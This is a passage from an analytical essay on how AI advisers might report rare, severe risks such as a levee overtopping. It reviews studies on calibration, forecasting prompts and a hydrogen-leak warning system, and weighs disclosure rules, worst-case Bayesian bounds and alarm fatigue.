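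Users can ask for unlikely outcomes by setting a maximum probability for each answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more varied answers when this maximum was lower, such as 1% or 0.1%. A planner could ask for five ways the levee might fail, each with a probability below 1%. This may turn up a danger that an ordinary request would miss, but the danger's real probability may not be below 1%.

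The stated probabilities are also incomplete. In the paper's coffee example, the probabilities of the five jokes add up to 62%, so the other 38% belongs to jokes that are not on the list. This doesn't matter for jokes, but a planner given a similar list of flood outcomes would need to know what the missing 38% contains.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The experiments on creative writing could not test calibration, because a joke has no correct probability. At best, the probabilities a model gives for jokes match how often such jokes occur in its training text. Probabilities for disasters that were based on the same frequencies could be badly misleading, because people write far more about plane crashes than about slow leaks.

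In one of the paper's experiments, models played people deciding how much of a $2 payment to give to charity. Verbalized sampling brought the spread of their donations closer to that of real participants. This is encouraging for ordinary variation, but the experiment did not test rare events.

Jang and colleagues measured this more directly by comparing GPT-4o's predictions with the real answers to 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They measured error as the share of the probability that would have to move to make the predicted and real distributions identical. The average error was 0.46 when they asked the model to play 100 different people, one at a time, and 0.22 when they asked it once for the percentages.

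That is a large improvement, but an error of 0.22 is still much larger than the probability of a rare disaster. A forecast that dropped the river's 9 m crest and was otherwise right would have an error of only 0.01. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which also predicts survey answers, found that when the public was divided, models asked directly put too much probability on one answer and too little on the others. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which asks models how likely each of 300 airports is as a travel destination, cites earlier evidence that language models are poorly calibrated with numbers.

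Asking a model to consider what could go wrong has not reliably improved its forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions. One prompt asked for a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and looks for the cause. Others asked for alternative scenarios or sources of uncertainty. None of these made a statistically significant difference, and a prompt asking for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts worse.

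However, the researchers used the Brier score, which changes little with errors about rare events. A premortem might therefore have uncovered some neglected disasters without improving the score. The models are also from 2024.

### What is known about the people who use such output

Two studies from 2026 examined questions closely related to how people use AI forecasts, but neither tested anyone who had to act on one.

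Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built prizewinning forecasting bots for a tournament. The builders often added complexity that did not help, and they tested their bots piecemeal. The tournament's default template combined several AI forecasts into a mean or a median, so a builder who kept that setting could, without choosing to, lose a warning that appeared in only one forecast. These interviews with successful builders don't show how often such losses occur.

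The other study concerns ships that run on hydrogen, a gas that can ignite once it makes up 4% of the air. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) present a system to warn operators of a leak during refuelling. One model estimates the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. Another then forecasts how much hydrogen will build up at each point, with a band showing the uncertainty.

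The bands were cautious by the usual measure, since in four test experiments the 95% bands contained 99% of the readings and the 50% bands contained 88%. But those figures apparently come from tests that gave the forecasting model the true size of the leak. In real use, the model would receive an estimate, and the estimate was far too low for the largest leaks because the training data contained few leaks that large.

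Using the estimate raised the average error from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen. Flehmig and colleagues consider this acceptable, but 2.5 points is more than half of the 4% concentration at which hydrogen can ignite. The band also doesn't account for error in the leak estimate. When the models that estimate the leak give different results, the system can raise a separate flag, but the band does not widen. An operator could therefore see a narrow, reassuring band during the most dangerous leak.

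Flehmig and colleagues also recommend involving operators in the design, training them to read the bands, and having them act cautiously when the uncertainty is high. This may be good advice, but the study did not test it, because no operator used the system.

### Putting the probability of each harm in the summary

A simple rule for an AI adviser would be to state the exceedance probability of every harm the user has named. For the town, the summary would have to include a sentence such as "The river has a 1% chance of overtopping the levee." This would keep the risk from the 9 m crest in view, however few scenarios the summary includes. Adding thresholds, such as losses above 10 million and above 500 million, would also show how large the harm could be. Software can catch some mistakes by checking that the probability never rises as the threshold rises.

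Given the doubts about calibration, the language model should not supply the number if a better source exists. When there is an ensemble, ordinary software can count the simulations that pass the threshold, and the language model can write the sentence that reports the result. The rule's main weakness is that someone has to name the harm first, so a town that asks only about the levee will learn nothing about a chemical plant upstream.

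### Listing the worst outcomes and the omissions

A broader rule would require the adviser to list the worst outcomes it considered and whatever it left out of the summary. The town's forecast could end with the line "Not shown: 10 of 1,000 simulations, all with a 9 m crest." A similar line in the summary of the Reactor Safety Study would have revealed the missing cancer figures.

Software can reliably produce such a list from an ensemble, but not from a written report, where a model has to judge what counts as an outcome. The model that wrote the summary may overlook the same harm again when it lists what it omitted. A separate model that sees both texts may do better, although nobody seems to have tested this for rare harms. Peters and Chin-Yee's results are a reason not to rely on telling the first model to be careful.

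The rule also cannot reveal an outcome that neither the model nor the report included, such as the wet spring missing from the 1997 forecasts for Grand Forks. Stating how much probability the listed outcomes cover would at least warn readers when the list is far from complete.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, offers a way to choose the outcomes. It recommends that planners focus on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, especially those they are poorly prepared for, instead of arguing about exact probabilities. This would favour the 9 m crest over the 7 m crest. But a town with a limited budget still needs at least rough probabilities to choose between preparing for floods and preparing for fires. The recommendation is untested, and language models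 drafted most of the report's text, with researchers directing and checking them.

### Showing disagreement between models

Publishing every model's forecast, as AIRO does, can reveal a warning that a median hides. But close agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right, because they learn from similar text.

The same caution applies to agreement between a model and the person it advises. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction. Telling a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced this overlap but did not consistently remove it.

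Suppose an official and an AI adviser each overlook 20% of dangers. If they do so independently, only 4% of dangers will get past both, but if they always overlook the same ones, 20% will. Byun and Wilder prove that when the quality of the AI's forecasts is uncertain, a person can be sure of benefiting from them only under certain conditions. If the person's and the AI's errors tend to go in the same direction, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for the person to be sure of benefiting. Their data come from forecasting questions and social science experiments, not rare disasters.

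### Reporting the highest plausible risk

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a more cautious rule for deciding whether an AI system may take an action. The system considers many hypotheses about how the world works and looks for one that is still plausible and makes harm likely. An adviser could use the same idea in a summary by reporting the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis.

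The rule depends on what counts as plausible. In a simple version, each hypothesis has a prior probability before the evidence and a posterior probability after it. The adviser keeps a hypothesis if

posterior probability ≥ δ × prior probability

where δ is a small number such as 0.05. If one of the hypotheses is true, the chance that it ever fails this test is at most δ. The reason is that when a hypothesis is true, the average value of its prior divided by its posterior is at most 1, so the ratio can rarely become large. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, then,

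true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the kept hypotheses

Suppose the town considers three hypotheses about the yearly chance of a 9 m crest, and then 20 years pass without one:

| Yearly chance of 9 m | Prior | Posterior | Posterior / prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 96.2% | 1.07 |
| 5% | 9% | 3.8% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.001 |

With δ at 0.05, the town rejects only the last hypothesis, so the adviser reports a risk of 5% a year. The posterior-weighted average risk over all three hypotheses is 0.67%. The average is the better estimate if the priors are reasonable, while 5% is how high the risk could be without contradicting the evidence.

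A stronger guarantee can greatly increase the reported risk. If the town wants a 99.95% probability that the true hypothesis stays on the list, δ falls to 0.0005. The last hypothesis is then kept, and the reported risk rises from 5% to 30%.

The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, which no one can promise for a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Language models do not normally keep such a list with a probability for each entry. The guarantee does not extend to taking the highest of four models' forecasts, because all four may be wrong.

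### False alarms and alarm fatigue

Reporting the highest plausible risk can be expensive if people act on it every time. Suppose the town could prevent all flood damage in a given year by spending 20 million on temporary barriers. Since a levee failure costs 1 billion, the barriers are worth buying when the risk exceeds 2%. The town would buy them if it used the maximum of 5%, even though the average of 0.67% is too low to justify them.

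If the true risk is 0.67%, buying the barriers every year for a century costs 2 billion and prevents an expected 670 million in damage. If it is 5%, the same spending prevents an expected 5 billion. Officials who see both figures in a summary can tell that the decision depends on which hypothesis is right, and that better evidence about the river may be worth paying for. They can't tell this from the maximum or the average alone.

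The number of warnings matters as well. If an adviser checks 50 possible harms every day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, users will get about 180 false alarms a year. If a real danger arises once a year and the adviser always detects it, more than 99% of the alarms will still be false.

Alarm fatigue, in which people who see mostly false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, can make a more sensitive system less safe. Suppose one alarm detects 99% of dangers but goes off so often that operators act on only 60% of its warnings, while another detects 90% and operators act on 95% of its warnings. Operators would act in about 59% of dangerous cases with the first alarm and about 86% with the second. These figures are invented, and neither of the 2026 studies of forecasting bots and hydrogen leaks measured alarm fatigue. Flehmig and colleagues argue that acting on an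 uncertain forecast adds no risk to the safety system, but they don't account for how operators might respond to a warning after a series of needless ones.

An adviser can report rare harms without sending an alert for each one. It could list the 1% risk to the levee in the same place in every summary and send an alert only when the risk is high enough to justify a precaution. Readers may learn to skip a line that never changes, so the summary should also point out when the figure changes. Someone may still miss it. In the hydrogen system, a conventional shutdown closes the valves when the sensors detect enough gas to ignite, regardless of what the AI forecast or whether an operator read it.
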